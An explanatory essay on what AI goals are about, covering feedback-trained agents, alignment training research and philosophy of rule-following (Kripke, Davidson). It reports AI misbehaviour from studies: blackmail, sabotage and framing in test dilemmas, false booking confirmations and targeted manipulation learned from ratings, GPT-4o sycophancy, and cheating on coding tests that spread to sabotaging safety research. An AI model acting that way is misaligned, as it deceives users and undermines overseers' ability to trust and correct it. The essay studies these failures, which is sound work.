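Five more models, each judging itself after hearing the user, continued for a year. They peaked at 52 around day 6 and finished at 5.

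Kongsilp also built a separate program, which the learning model could not alter, to score users' reactions. Its second version scored politeness as approval. When one simulated shopper asked for loafers, got nothing, warmly thanked the model for trying and left, the program gave this reaction its top score. Three of five models learned from such farewells on the first night and fell to between 0 and 3. The third version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. With it, four of five models reached 53 to 60 after two weeks. By day 60 those four had declined to between 9 and 22, for reasons Kongsilp doesn't know, even though at least 90 percent of their lessons were real successes.

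Even an accurate reader doesn't solve the problem of hidden errors that Lang and colleagues described. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers couldn't see the database where the agent worked, and they sincerely thanked it for jobs it had botched. The reader understood them correctly, but 80 percent of the resulting lessons came from failed jobs. Over 30 days, a larger model with 1.7 billion parameters went from completing 23 percent of tasks to 4 percent. Bad lessons may not explain the whole decline, because models that learned only from true successes also fell, to 13 percent. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4 and 13 percent could be chance.

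The shopping models' average score rose from 13 to 63 after two weeks of learning from true outcomes, but nearly all the improvement came from learning to complete a purchase. Before training, they bought something on only 19 percent of the test tasks and mostly ran out of steps on the rest. Afterward, they bought something on 99 percent, but the average match between a purchase and the request fell from 67 to 63. A developer who saw only the overall score might think the models had become better at getting shoppers what they wanted.

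The models that collapsed bought something on only 4 percent of tasks. They had lost the habit of buying, but their scores are not evidence that they had acquired a new goal, such as disappointing shoppers.

### Training on actions and training on reasons

If feedback often teaches a habit that works only in one store, it matters what makes training generalize. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using synthetic training data instead of user feedback. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 as an agent in fictional dilemmas where it could advance its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. It took these harmful actions 22 percent of the time.

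Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted temptations very similar to those in the test. The rate at which the model gave in fell only to 15 percent. It fell to about 3 percent with new transcripts in which the assistant still resisted but was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons. Both sets showed the right action, so the explanations seem to have made most of the difference.

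In a third set of examples, which looked much less like the test, a user faced the dilemma and the assistant only had to give advice. With 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this data, the model did as well as with 85 million tokens of the explained dilemmas, misbehaving about 1 percent of the time. It also did best on a broader audit of its conduct. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the model misbehaved 19 percent of the time.

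Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, which lowered the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. In related experiments, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through further reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and receives rewards.

Reasons may help because they fit fewer goals than behavior alone does. An AI that refuses to blackmail an engineer could care about people, be avoiding blackmail in particular, or recognize this kind of test. An explanation that appeals to honesty and legitimate oversight fits caring about people more naturally than the other two, and it also applies to cases where blackmail isn't an option.

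But the experiments measured how often the model misbehaved in invented cases, how it scored on audits and how it answered questions about its values. The reasons were part of the text that the model learned to write, so it could do well on these measures either by acting on those reasons or by playing a character who gives them. Two of the findings give some support to the second possibility. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think, and this gap remained in the later Claude Opus 4.5.

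Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gave a less hopeful assessment from the same company, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, found better generalization. They had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark kept out of the search, in audits that ran over several turns, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic cautions that such audits are only proxies for misconduct in real use, and that nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

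These findings may all be right, because making a model less deceptive on a new test of deception is a smaller step than giving it a character that holds everywhere. User ratings are more like the transcripts that only showed the right action, since they mark conduct as good or bad without giving a reason. If the email assistant's user explains that she needs the receipt in case the washing machine breaks, she may teach it something that also applies to manuals and guarantees, but Kutasov and colleagues didn't test this kind of feedback.

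### When good ratings reward pleasing people

Training on ratings can also teach a model to get good ratings by whatever means work. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues used simulated users' ratings as the reward for language models that gave advice, held therapy-like conversations and made bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Some told users that a booking had gone through when the booking system had returned an error.

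Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Adding safety training or filtering the examples with another model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

The false confirmations count against the explanation that the model was trying to give users what they wanted but misjudged what that was, since nobody wants to arrive at a restaurant without the table they were promised. The targeting of particular users suggests a goal of winning approval but doesn't establish one. Training strengthens whatever earned a good rating, so a model could have learned separate habits, such as confirming every booking and encouraging users who write in a certain way, without having approval as a goal. Both explanations predict the harmful behavior that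 the experiments measured and how it varied between users.

A similar problem appeared in a real product in late April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model scored well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt "slightly off", but OpenAI went ahead. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions for each conversation) on Sunday night, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

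The episode is weaker evidence that training on ratings produces flattery than people often claim, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. The ratings probably amplified the shift toward flattery, but nobody outside the company can separate their effect from that of the other changes.

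The model's goal is even harder to identify. It might have been seeking approval, trying to help people it thought wanted encouragement, or repeating a tone that training had favored. Changing the system prompt removed much of the flattery without changing the weights, but this doesn't show which explanation is right. A model that was trying to help would stop flattering users if told they disliked it, but so would a model with only a habit of flattery, if its instructions were strong enough to override the habit.

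After GPT‑4o became sycophantic, OpenAI said it would test models for sycophancy before releasing them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users regret an impulsive plan a week later, but not when they never discover their mistake.

### Extra data and different framing

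Sometimes a small change in training does alter what a system pursues. The classic example is CoinRun, a video game where a character runs and jumps toward a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agents still avoided every obstacle and ran to the right-hand end, often passing the coin. This is *goal misgeneralization*, where a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something its designers didn't intend.

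The researchers found that moving the coin in as few as 2 percent of the training levels made agents much less likely to head for the wall instead of the coin. If these agents have goals in the thin sense in which a thermostat has one, training on those levels changed what their goals were about, because agents trained without them would have headed for the wall. This is constitutive narrowing, and it happened through a lasting change in the agents' weights.

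The experiment measured how often agents reached the coin, which is limited evidence of what their goal was. An agent that reliably reaches the coin might be after the coin, anything round and yellow, or whatever ends the level. In another experiment from the same paper, agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They tended to choose the gem, which suggests that color had already mattered during training.

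Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) followed this up in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* by training more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze. They concluded that the agents found their target through one of the image's color channels, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance details, could change an agent's preference. The full training process gave each agent a preference, but the examples alone didn't determine which one.

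With language models, the wording around the examples can make a similar difference. In *inoculation prompting*, developers train a model on examples of a behavior they don't want, but add an instruction that asks for the behavior, then remove the instruction after training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues illustrate this in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) with replies written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these replies would normally pick up both traits. If each example comes with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learns to write in capitals but still answers in English once the instruction is removed. Their explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so there is less pressure during training to change the model's default.

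Kutasov and colleagues used the same principle in reverse. They put an instruction to pursue goals ruthlessly before examples of good conduct, and report that this reduced misbehavior more. The instruction conflicts with the good conduct, so training has to change the model more to produce it.

In a paper published at the same time, Wichers and colleagues applied the technique to sycophancy. They trained a model on math exchanges in which the user's proposed answer was always right, so a model that checked the math and one that simply agreed would give the same replies. Adding an instruction to treat the user's answer as correct during training made the model less sycophantic once the instruction was removed.

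MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Their models learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem, and then misbehaved in other ways, including sabotaging code meant for safety research. When one line in the prompt presented the cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated in over 99 percent of cases, but the other misbehavior fell by 75 to 90 percent.

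These studies measured how often an unwanted trait appeared after training, and a lower rate is consistent with several goals. The model that cheated with permission may have kept a good goal and treated cheating as part of the task. It may instead have learned to do whatever its prompt allows, and its behavior would look the same until a prompt allowed something worse.

Identical feedback can therefore affect the email assistant differently, depending on the instruction used in training. Its user might approve a hundred deletions, all of them sensible. A developer could train the assistant on her approvals with an instruction to do whatever pleases her, with an instruction to protect her interests, or with no instruction. If inoculation works here as it did with the math exchanges, the assistant trained with the instruction to please her would end up less eager to please than the one trained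 with no instruction. She would probably never see the instruction.

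## Whether an answer can settle which rule is meant

A user who wonders what her assistant has learned from a hundred approvals can try telling it what she meant. Suppose the email assistant asks whether "unimportant mail" means newsletters, and she replies, "No, I meant anything I would not miss." That rules out one reading but leaves others. She doesn't know that the letter from her old friend has arrived, so in one sense she would not miss it, but in another sense she would, because she would be sorry to lose it if she knew.

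The assistant can ask which of these rules she meant, but her answer will also be in words that could fit more than one rule. Kripke's puzzle about plus and quus suggests that no number of further answers would settle which one she meant.

### Plus and quus

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains the puzzle, which Kripke drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A skeptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*:

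x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

If the skeptic is right, she should have answered 5 to keep using the word as she did before. Her earlier sums don't rule this out, because they all fit both functions.

Kripke thought the suggestion was crazy, but if it is false, some fact about her should make it false. The skeptic allows her a perfect memory and access to every fact about her own mind and behavior. If she still can't find a fact that picks out plus, ignorance can't be the reason, so the skeptic concludes that no such fact exists. This is a claim of indeterminacy, although the philosopher Hannah Ginsborg reads the challenge as one about knowledge.

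The puzzle applies to intentions and desires as well as words, because they also divide outcomes into those that fit and those that don't. So it arises both for what the user meant and for what the assistant's goal is about. A quus-like rule for mail might be "remove what she would not miss from inboxes of up to 50,000 messages, and remove everything from larger ones". If her inbox has never held more than 50,000 messages, all her answers and approvals fit this rule.

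She could protest that she meant her rule to apply whatever the size of the inbox. Kripke considered a similar reply, that someone who can add has a general instruction in their mind. The skeptic can reinterpret that instruction too, just as he could say that by "whatever the size" she meant any size up to 50,000.

### The regress of clarifications

Applied to the assistant's questions, the argument runs:

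1. Any answer the user gives fits more than one rule for cases nobody has discussed.
2. Such an answer picks out one rule only if an interpretation specifies how to take it.
3. An interpretation consists of further words or thoughts, which also fit more than one rule.
4. The user can supply only finitely many answers and interpretations.

Therefore, no series of answers makes it the case that she meant one rule.

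The claim about her answers is true if strange rules count. Combining the answers doesn't help, because a year of them is one long answer. But she can still remove the ordinary ambiguity in "miss" by saying, "Keep anything I would be sorry to lose, even if I would never find out." The regress is no reason for the assistant to keep asking after that. A question about inboxes of 50,000 messages would waste her time, and the skeptic could move the limit to 60,000.

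Her answers are certainly finite, which matters because an infinite list with a verdict on every possible letter would settle which letters to delete, at least if nobody questioned what "delete" meant. It is also hard to deny that an interpretation, meaning a restatement of the rule, can itself be reinterpreted.

The weak point of the argument is the claim that only an interpretation could pick out the rule. Most replies to Kripke reject that claim, but they disagree about what does pick it out.

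### Dispositions

The most widely discussed reply is that the woman means plus because she is disposed to answer with the sum. A disposition doesn't need interpreting, and it covers questions nobody has asked her. What the user meant would likewise depend on what she would say or do about each letter if it came up.

One difficulty for the view that dispositions fix meaning is explaining error. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith regularly forgets to carry and says that 19 + 19 is 28. We want to say that Smith means plus and gets the sum wrong, but on this view Smith means some other function, for which 28 is correct. Likewise, the user who says "delete" whenever her landlord writes under his new company name would have made no mistake, because deleting those letters would be part of what she meant.

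On the simple dispositional view, Yue's agent may have had the rule of seeking approval only in small inboxes, and followed it perfectly. A machine can easily behave this way, though nobody suspects a user of meaning something that changes with the size of her inbox.

Jared Warren (2020) tries to solve the problem by counting only stable dispositions in normal conditions, when someone is clearheaded and nothing is interfering. This could help with Yue's agent, since losing an instruction looks like interference. It doesn't help with the landlord's letters, because a clearheaded user may still not know his company's new name. Critics of Warren point out that a clearheaded person could mean a quus-like function and give the ordinary sum by mistake. To exclude this case, the definition of "normal" would have to require that the person means plus, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

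The other difficulty is that some numbers are too large for anyone to add, so nobody has a disposition to add them. Simon Blackburn replies that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though it would decay before it got there. Paul Boghossian answers that the glass could be there with its physical makeup unchanged, whereas the woman might need a brain the size of the universe. With that brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody thinks she therefore has the potential to be world champion. The objection matters less for mail than for arithmetic, because nobody will ever lose a letter to a rule that goes wrong only in inboxes too large for any computer. People will lose letters if the rule includes her mistakes.

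If dispositions determine what a request or goal is about, a further question may only reveal a disposition the user already had. Or it may lead her to consider receipts for the first time and form a new disposition, which then helps determine what her request is about. Retraining the assistant on her feedback could help determine what its goal is about in the same way. But on the simple version of this view, any mistake the assistant learns to make reliably becomes part of its goal.

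### More natural candidates

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) defends the obvious response that adding is going on in the same way and quadding is not. He argues that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that the things that share them really are alike. When several meanings fit what a person says and does, the more natural ones are better candidates for what she means. Plus is therefore a better candidate than quus, whose definition joins two unlike cases.

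This would also eliminate the 50,000-message rule, and her ordinary answers could then settle which of the remaining rules she meant. When she says to keep letters she would be sorry to lose even if she never found out, her answer may leave only one natural candidate. It would then help make it true that she meant that rule.

Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness can cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a further problem: people know what they mean without working out which hypothesis about themselves is most natural. James Shaw (2023) keeps Lewis's basic idea but relies on everyday notions of regularity. On his view, a speaker means plus because plus is the most uniform way to continue her clearly good answers.

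Even if Lewis is right about quus, naturalness may not decide between the goals that matter most for the assistant. Serving the user's wishes and avoiding her corrections are both fairly natural goals, and neither changes arbitrarily at some number, as quus does. Further interaction could still favor one, but only if it includes cases where they differ, such as a loss she would never notice.

### Grasping a rule without interpreting it

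Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that there is a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation. Someone who has learned to add doesn't interpret "plus" before answering 125. John McDowell argues that Kripke was wrong to assume that whatever is in a person's mind needs interpretation before it can apply to anything, so the regress never begins. Alexander Miller holds that training in a practice lets a person apply a rule without inferring what it requires.

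This seems right about how people understand each other. A friend helping with the user's mail would probably know what she meant by "miss" without a definition. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that we can still ask what makes one way of going on correct. McDowell regards the demand for an answer as part of the confusion. Miller says it is a basic fact that someone intends to add and not to quadd. Kripke found this type of answer desperate because it leaves the fact mysterious.

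On this view, "you should have kept that one" helps as training rather than as another definition. Miller thinks such training almost always works on people because they share natural reactions. Machines are not guaranteed to share them, and after training the CoinRun agents often ran to the wall instead of the coin. A language model has learned from human writing and may share more of our sense of how to apply a rule to new cases, as the agents in LHAW did when they reliably worked out an omitted detail. But the account provides no test of whether a model has grasped the rule or acquired a habit that matches it so far.

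### A community that corrects

The solution Kripke offered on Wittgenstein's behalf accepts that no fact about a person makes her mean addition by "plus". It describes when a community is entitled to say that she does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her answers must agree with other people's often enough, especially on simple sums, and her mistakes must not be bizarre. These judgments are useful because, for example, a customer who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts the same way.

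Boghossian and others argue that this solution undermines itself. Checking whether someone's answers agree with the community's also involves following a rule, so if there are no facts about which rule anyone follows, there is no fact about whether she has passed the check. George Wilson instead interprets the solution as allowing facts about meaning that people settle only over time. Critics reply that this makes correctness too subjective or lets the skeptic's puzzle return. Still, Wilson's idea fits the case of the receipts the user had never thought about, since her answer plausibly settles what her request covers from then on.

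On Kripke's version, further corrections give people better or worse grounds for saying that the assistant understands "unimportant", but they don't uncover or create a fact about what it means. An assistant that avoids corrections would do well by this standard, because it agrees with the user wherever she checks. So people can have grounds for saying that it has understood her request without having grounds for any claim about its goal. They could apply a stricter standard to goals that includes what the assistant does when nobody is checking.

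A single user correcting the system is also a very small community. If she mistakenly calls her landlord's letter junk, somebody else may have to correct her. Davidson thought two speakers could be enough, provided they respond to each other and to a shared world.

### Arvan's argument from finite tests

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American, Arvan (2025) makes a related argument against the possibility of reliable alignment. One model might have learned to tell humans the truth, and another to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie. All the data from before that date fit both. The date has passed, but the argument works equally well with a later one.

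Arvan thinks examining a model's internal workings doesn't help, because researchers can observe them only in the conditions they have tried. Giving the model a goal such as "do what people prefer" doesn't help either, because it may have learned a deviant version of that goal. He concludes that AI can behave acceptably only under the kinds of policing, military force and social incentives that restrain people.

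The usual reply is that this reasoning would defeat all induction. Everything we have seen of grass fits both "green" and "grue", which means green until some future date and blue afterward. A car's brakes may have worked until now because they follow the rule "work until Tuesday". If finite evidence could never favor the ordinary hypothesis, nobody could trust the brakes, and Arvan couldn't expect policing to keep restraining anyone. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes underdetermination as a feature of all inference from finite evidence, which investigators can resolve only by adding assumptions.

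Arvan also emphasizes that infinitely many misaligned possibilities fit the evidence, which may make misalignment seem likely. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticize this kind of inference, though their target is Joe Carlsmith's argument about AIs that behave well in order to gain power later. They describe a neural network that trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all 992 problems right is

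19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

Almost all of these functions resemble quus, because they match addition on the training problems and go wrong nearly everywhere else. If each were equally likely, the network would almost certainly have learned a bad one, but it learned to solve new problems. Belrose and Pope cite researchers who rewarded failure on a separate set of examples and so produced networks that fit their training data but fail elsewhere. But ordinary training strongly favors networks that generalize.

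Counting possibilities also requires deciding which ones are equally likely. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. The chance that a random line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on how the line is chosen. One commenter objects that friendly goals would be rare under almost any method not designed to favor them. The author replies that most DNA sequences able to produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it no legs, yet selection can reliably produce legs. Both sides therefore need to know what training selects for.

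### What the reply leaves standing

The reply shows that a rival hypothesis can fit the data without being a serious competitor. It doesn't refute Santos-Grueiro's narrower result that finite tests leave a class of hypotheses rather than a single one. He agrees that such tests are still informative.

Some rivals are also much less arbitrary than quus. We have no reason to expect a model to start lying on a particular date, but a model with a hidden goal would have a reason to behave well until it gained power. The correction-avoiding assistant likewise has a reason to act differently where the user can't see. Brakes work the same whether or not someone is inspecting them, so their record is more trustworthy evidence than that of a system that can recognize a test. How much this should worry us depends on how often training produces such systems, which researchers can investigate.

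Even overwhelming evidence that the assistant serves the user's wishes would not answer Kripke's question of what makes this true. Belrose and Pope reply that talk of goals is a way of classifying behavior, and that there is no precise inner goal beyond it. They consider it enough for a system to behave well in every situation it is likely to encounter. The two assistants would still differ by this standard, since a friend's letter could easily end up among the promotions.

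Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya (2024), in *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment*, draw a more constructive lesson from Wittgenstein. They argue that the factors he identified as bringing people into agreement can guide developers in assembling training data and writing fixed guardrails. They also think existing successful alignment techniques are consistent with his philosophy. Their approach could help a model continue a rule as people do even if nobody can refute the skeptic, but it wouldn't satisfy Arvan, who wants a guarantee about untested conditions.

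### Turning the puzzle into a test

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply the puzzle to language models. A good benchmark score, like a history of correct sums, doesn't show that a model has learned the general rule. So they test whether models can state a rule and keep applying it as the cases grow.

In one experiment, researchers trained Lucie-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, to add numbers of up to 30 digits. It got 98.6 percent of these sums right, but only 13.6 percent when the numbers were one or two digits longer, and 2.3 percent when they were three or four digits longer. This is roughly the behavior we would expect from a quus-like rule, which matches addition only within the range of past use.

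Another experiment used 214 pairs of word problems. In one problem, Janet has 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to write the general formula, (a − b − c) × d, and then apply it to a problem with the same structure about a laboratory's ceramic parts. When solving the new problems directly, the larger of two Qwen3 models scored 91.6 percent and the smaller scored 90.2 percent. When they had to use their own formulas, they scored 86.9 and 72.0 percent. With much larger numbers, these scores fell to 43.5 and 30.4 percent.

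The researchers also gave models an explicit rule for adding digit by digit and asked them to write out each step. The larger Qwen3 model got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but it carried out the steps correctly in only 24 of those 90. So a model can have a rule in its context and reach the right answer some other way. An email assistant that keeps the right letters after a clarification may not be applying the rule its user gave it.

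These failures don't show that the models mean something other than addition by "+". A person who tried to add 35-digit numbers in her head would also make mistakes, and we would say she had lost track. Barman and colleagues expect someone who has the rule to get worse gradually rather than collapse, but they acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate trouble with adding from trouble with representing long numbers. They tested open models with at most 70 billion parameters, which are well behind the strongest current systems. Better scores wouldn't resolve Kripke's problem either, since they would only add more cases to a finite record.

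They also point out that a community holds a speaker to a rule by continuing to correct her, while a benchmark is a fixed set of past judgments. Deployment is closer to the speaker's situation, because a user can object to a deletion that nobody anticipated. But as Barman and colleagues observe, ongoing correction settles which continuation is right without revealing what produces it. When the user tells her assistant that it should have kept her friend's letter, she settles how it should treat such letters, but it might keep the next one either because she wants it or because she complained about the last one.

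## Davidson's triangulation, and whether a clarifying exchange is a case of it

In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson argued that a creature can have thoughts only if it communicates with another about a world they share. This gives conversation a larger role than correcting people's use of a rule. If he was right, talking with a user might do more than inform a system or give observers evidence about it. It might also be constitutive narrowing, in which the exchange itself helps determine what the system's thoughts, and perhaps its goals, are about.

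Davidson explained the idea with an analogy. A man bolted to the ground can tell that an object lies somewhere along a line from him, but not how far away it is. If he can move, he can sight the object from two places and work out the distance, as surveyors do when they triangulate. Two people talking about an object also have two lines to it, and the language between them is the baseline. Davidson admitted that he couldn't prove conversation was the only source of the idea of an objective world, so he offered the analogy instead. He gave a fuller argument in *Three Varieties of Knowledge* (1991) and *The Second Person* (1992).

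### The argument

Suppose someone rings a bell whenever she feeds a dog, until the dog salivates at the sound alone. We naturally say that the dog is responding to the bell, but it would also salivate if something else made the air near its ears vibrate in the same way, or stimulated the same nerves. These nearer causes are also more reliable, because the bell has no effect when something blocks the sound. Similarly, if a child has learned to say "table" when she sees one, her word could be about tables or about patterns of light reaching her eyes.

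Davidson's answer depends on three patterns of similarity. The child responds to tables in similar ways, her teacher finds tables similar, and he also finds her utterances of "table" similar. Lines drawn from each of them toward what they are responding to meet at the table. The light reaching the child's eyes isn't on the teacher's line. Davidson stressed that the teacher does more than help us find out what the child means. For a creature with no such partner, he wrote, "there can be no answer to the question", so he was claiming that the answer is indeterminate, not just underdetermined by the evidence.

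The argument has five premises:

1. What a basic word or thought is about depends partly on what typically causes it.
2. Every response has many causes, and nothing about a creature on its own singles out one of them.
3. A second creature that responds to the same thing, and to the first creature's responses, can single one out.
4. To have thoughts and not just reactions, a creature must also understand that it can be wrong.
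5. It can come to understand this only by communicating with someone else.

It follows that a creature can have thoughts about the world only if it has communicated with another.

The premise about being wrong separates thinking from merely reacting. A sunflower that turns toward a lamp has made a mistake in a sense, but we don't suppose it can think that it made one. Someone who reaches into his pocket for a coin and is surprised to find none has recognized that his earlier belief was false. To do that, he needs the idea that things are a certain way regardless of what he believes.

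On Davidson's account, other people give us the idea of error when they react unexpectedly. Once two creatures have learned to link each other's reactions with things around them, each can notice when the other's reaction doesn't match. Agreement doesn't define truth, since both may be wrong, but an occasional mismatch gives them a use for the idea of error. Unlike Kripke's community solution, Davidson's account doesn't require them to use words in the same way. If the world had only two speakers, one of Sherpa and one of English, they could still learn to understand each other.

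The conclusion covers desires as well as beliefs. If someone says he wants an apple, and we reply that he has one in the tree, he will explain that he wants it in his hand or his stomach. He wants a certain condition to be true, and that condition is the content of his goal. So if Davidson's argument works, goals also depend on communication for their content.

### Skin or cow, cow or color

When a child sees a cow and says "cow", a long chain of causes has led to her word. The word might be about the stimulation of her nerves, the light on its way to her eyes, the cow, or any earlier cause, back to the Big Bang. Verheggen (2017), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, calls this the *distance problem*. Even if the relevant cause is located where the cow is, it could be the animal, its color, its shape, or the cow and the field together. She calls this the *aspect problem*.

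Both problems arise for an email assistant that files a shop's message as unimportant. The assistant may be responding to the characters in the message or to the shop that sent it. The relevant aspect could be that the message advertises something, that it contains an unsubscribe link, or that the user has never opened a similar message.

Davidson's *Externalisms* uses two lionesses hunting a gazelle to show how far interaction without language can go. If we watch one lioness, we choose what to treat as the object of her attention, and we choose the gazelle because it catches ours. When two hunt together, each watching both the gazelle and the other lioness, we can look for a cause that their responses share. That cause is the gazelle, because what happens in one lioness's eyes and brain is not shared with the other. Davidson thought this *primitive triangulation* could locate what the lionesses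 were responding to without giving them any concept of a gazelle.

*Linguistic triangulation* takes place between creatures who can say what they think is there, disagree about it, and know that they disagree. Davidson thought that differences in behavior alone would not give anyone the idea of error. Suppose everyone in a group says "cow" at real cows, but only one member also says it at a fake one. We could call him wrong, or say that he has a different disposition. Fear of punishment can't by itself teach him that anything is wrong with his action beyond the fact "that others don't like it".

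An assistant might learn nothing from its user's complaints except to avoid corrections. Davidson thought that a creature that also had the idea of being wrong would show it by being willing to change its mind to fit new observations, and not just because others disagreed.

### Ludwig's objections

Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, argues that adding a second creature solves neither problem. Suppose two people are watching the news on television and cry out at the same moment. The picture on the screen caused both cries, but so did the signal in the cable, the broadcast from the studio, and the event abroad that the program was covering. Choosing the nearest shared cause doesn't help, because that would be the light in front of the screen, as Ludwig (2020) points out in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*.

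He also argues that the causal facts don't determine which similarities matter. Given only those facts, the viewers could be responding to floods, or to anything that is either a flood or a football result. We ignore the second category because it seems unnatural to us, but that is a fact about our own psychology, and Davidson wanted public facts, described without mentioning thoughts, to settle what any creature thinks. Relying on our own categories also assumes that the creature groups things as we do. This is reasonable for another person but not for every possible thinker, since some animals sort the world by smell and others might do so by magnetic fields. It is particularly risky for machines. The maze agents that found their target through one color channel of the image, for example, grouped things in a way their designers hadn't expected.

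Ludwig's other main objection is that actual interaction may be unnecessary. When we check which concepts someone has, we look at what she can do with them, not at how she acquired them. A person alone also seems able to discover that she was wrong. She might think she sees a man on a hillside, walk closer, and find only a withered tree. Her two views of the same spot, a few minutes apart, give her a reason to abandon her earlier belief.

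Ludwig develops the objection by imagining an exact physical duplicate of a living person, formed by chance from sand, seawater and coconuts on a desert island. The duplicate, whom he calls Robin, has never met anyone, but she has all the original's dispositions. She appears to gather blackberries, and when she returns to find the bush bare she makes the sounds "Damn, I thought there were more berries here". A visitor could talk with her fluently from the first minute.

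Suppose that a duplicate of the original person's best friend, Friday, forms on the other side of the island, and that the two meet and argue about a bush. Davidson would say that Robin's words had no definite meaning while she was alone. If so, everything she did could also be interpreted in a radically different way. Friday could be given a matching interpretation, and the two interpretations should still fit together after the meeting. The meeting therefore can't make their thoughts definite, and if Robin couldn't think before it, neither of them can think after it. Ludwig suggests that thought may require the ability to communicate, but not actually having communicated.

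Robin is the human counterpart of the duplicate assistant that never had the original's conversations. If Ludwig is right, the duplicate's goal has the same content as the original's, and an exchange with a user affects that content only through the dispositions it leaves the assistant with.

### Verheggen's reply

Verheggen accepts part of this criticism. She thinks that primitive triangulation leaves the aspect problem unsolved, and that solving the distance problem doesn't require a second creature, because we can rightly describe even a solitary animal as responding to things around it. But she denies that causal facts were ever supposed to settle the relevant aspect. In her view, speakers must settle it themselves by treating some cases as the same and others as different. To do so, they must be able to distinguish what seems the same to them from what is the same, and they need each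 other to draw that distinction.

Her main example comes from her 2016 book with Robert Myers, which Thornton (2021) examines critically in *Triangulation*. Two people have been picking blackberries and come to a bare bush. One says it is the same bush as before, now empty, and the other says they took a wrong turn. Neither can settle it by insisting, so they have to work out an answer together. Even to disagree, they need a shared understanding of what each is saying. Someone alone could decide either way, and whatever she decided would be right by her own standards.

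Verheggen (2020), in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, says that Ludwig makes the aspect problem insoluble by looking at Robin and Friday from outside, because an observer who can't interact with them can't solve it for either one. We can understand how two people come to distinguish truth from appearance only by considering how they settle a dispute, and that means describing them as already meaning something by what they say.

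Verheggen acknowledges that this makes the account circular, since it explains meaning by describing people who already mean things. She doesn't think the circle is vicious, because the account gives only necessary conditions for meaning something and isn't meant to build meaning out of anything simpler. For example, nobody could mean *table* by "table" unless some of her words had acquired their meaning through linguistic triangulation, though "table" needn't be one of them.

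Thornton objects that the solitary berry-picker can do more than Verheggen allows, such as drawing a map of the wood, with distances in paces, and using it to check whether she took a wrong turn. The map wouldn't prove the point, but neither would a companion's word. He adds that Verheggen assumes the two companions can think when she asks how they settle disputes, so she should assume the same of someone alone.

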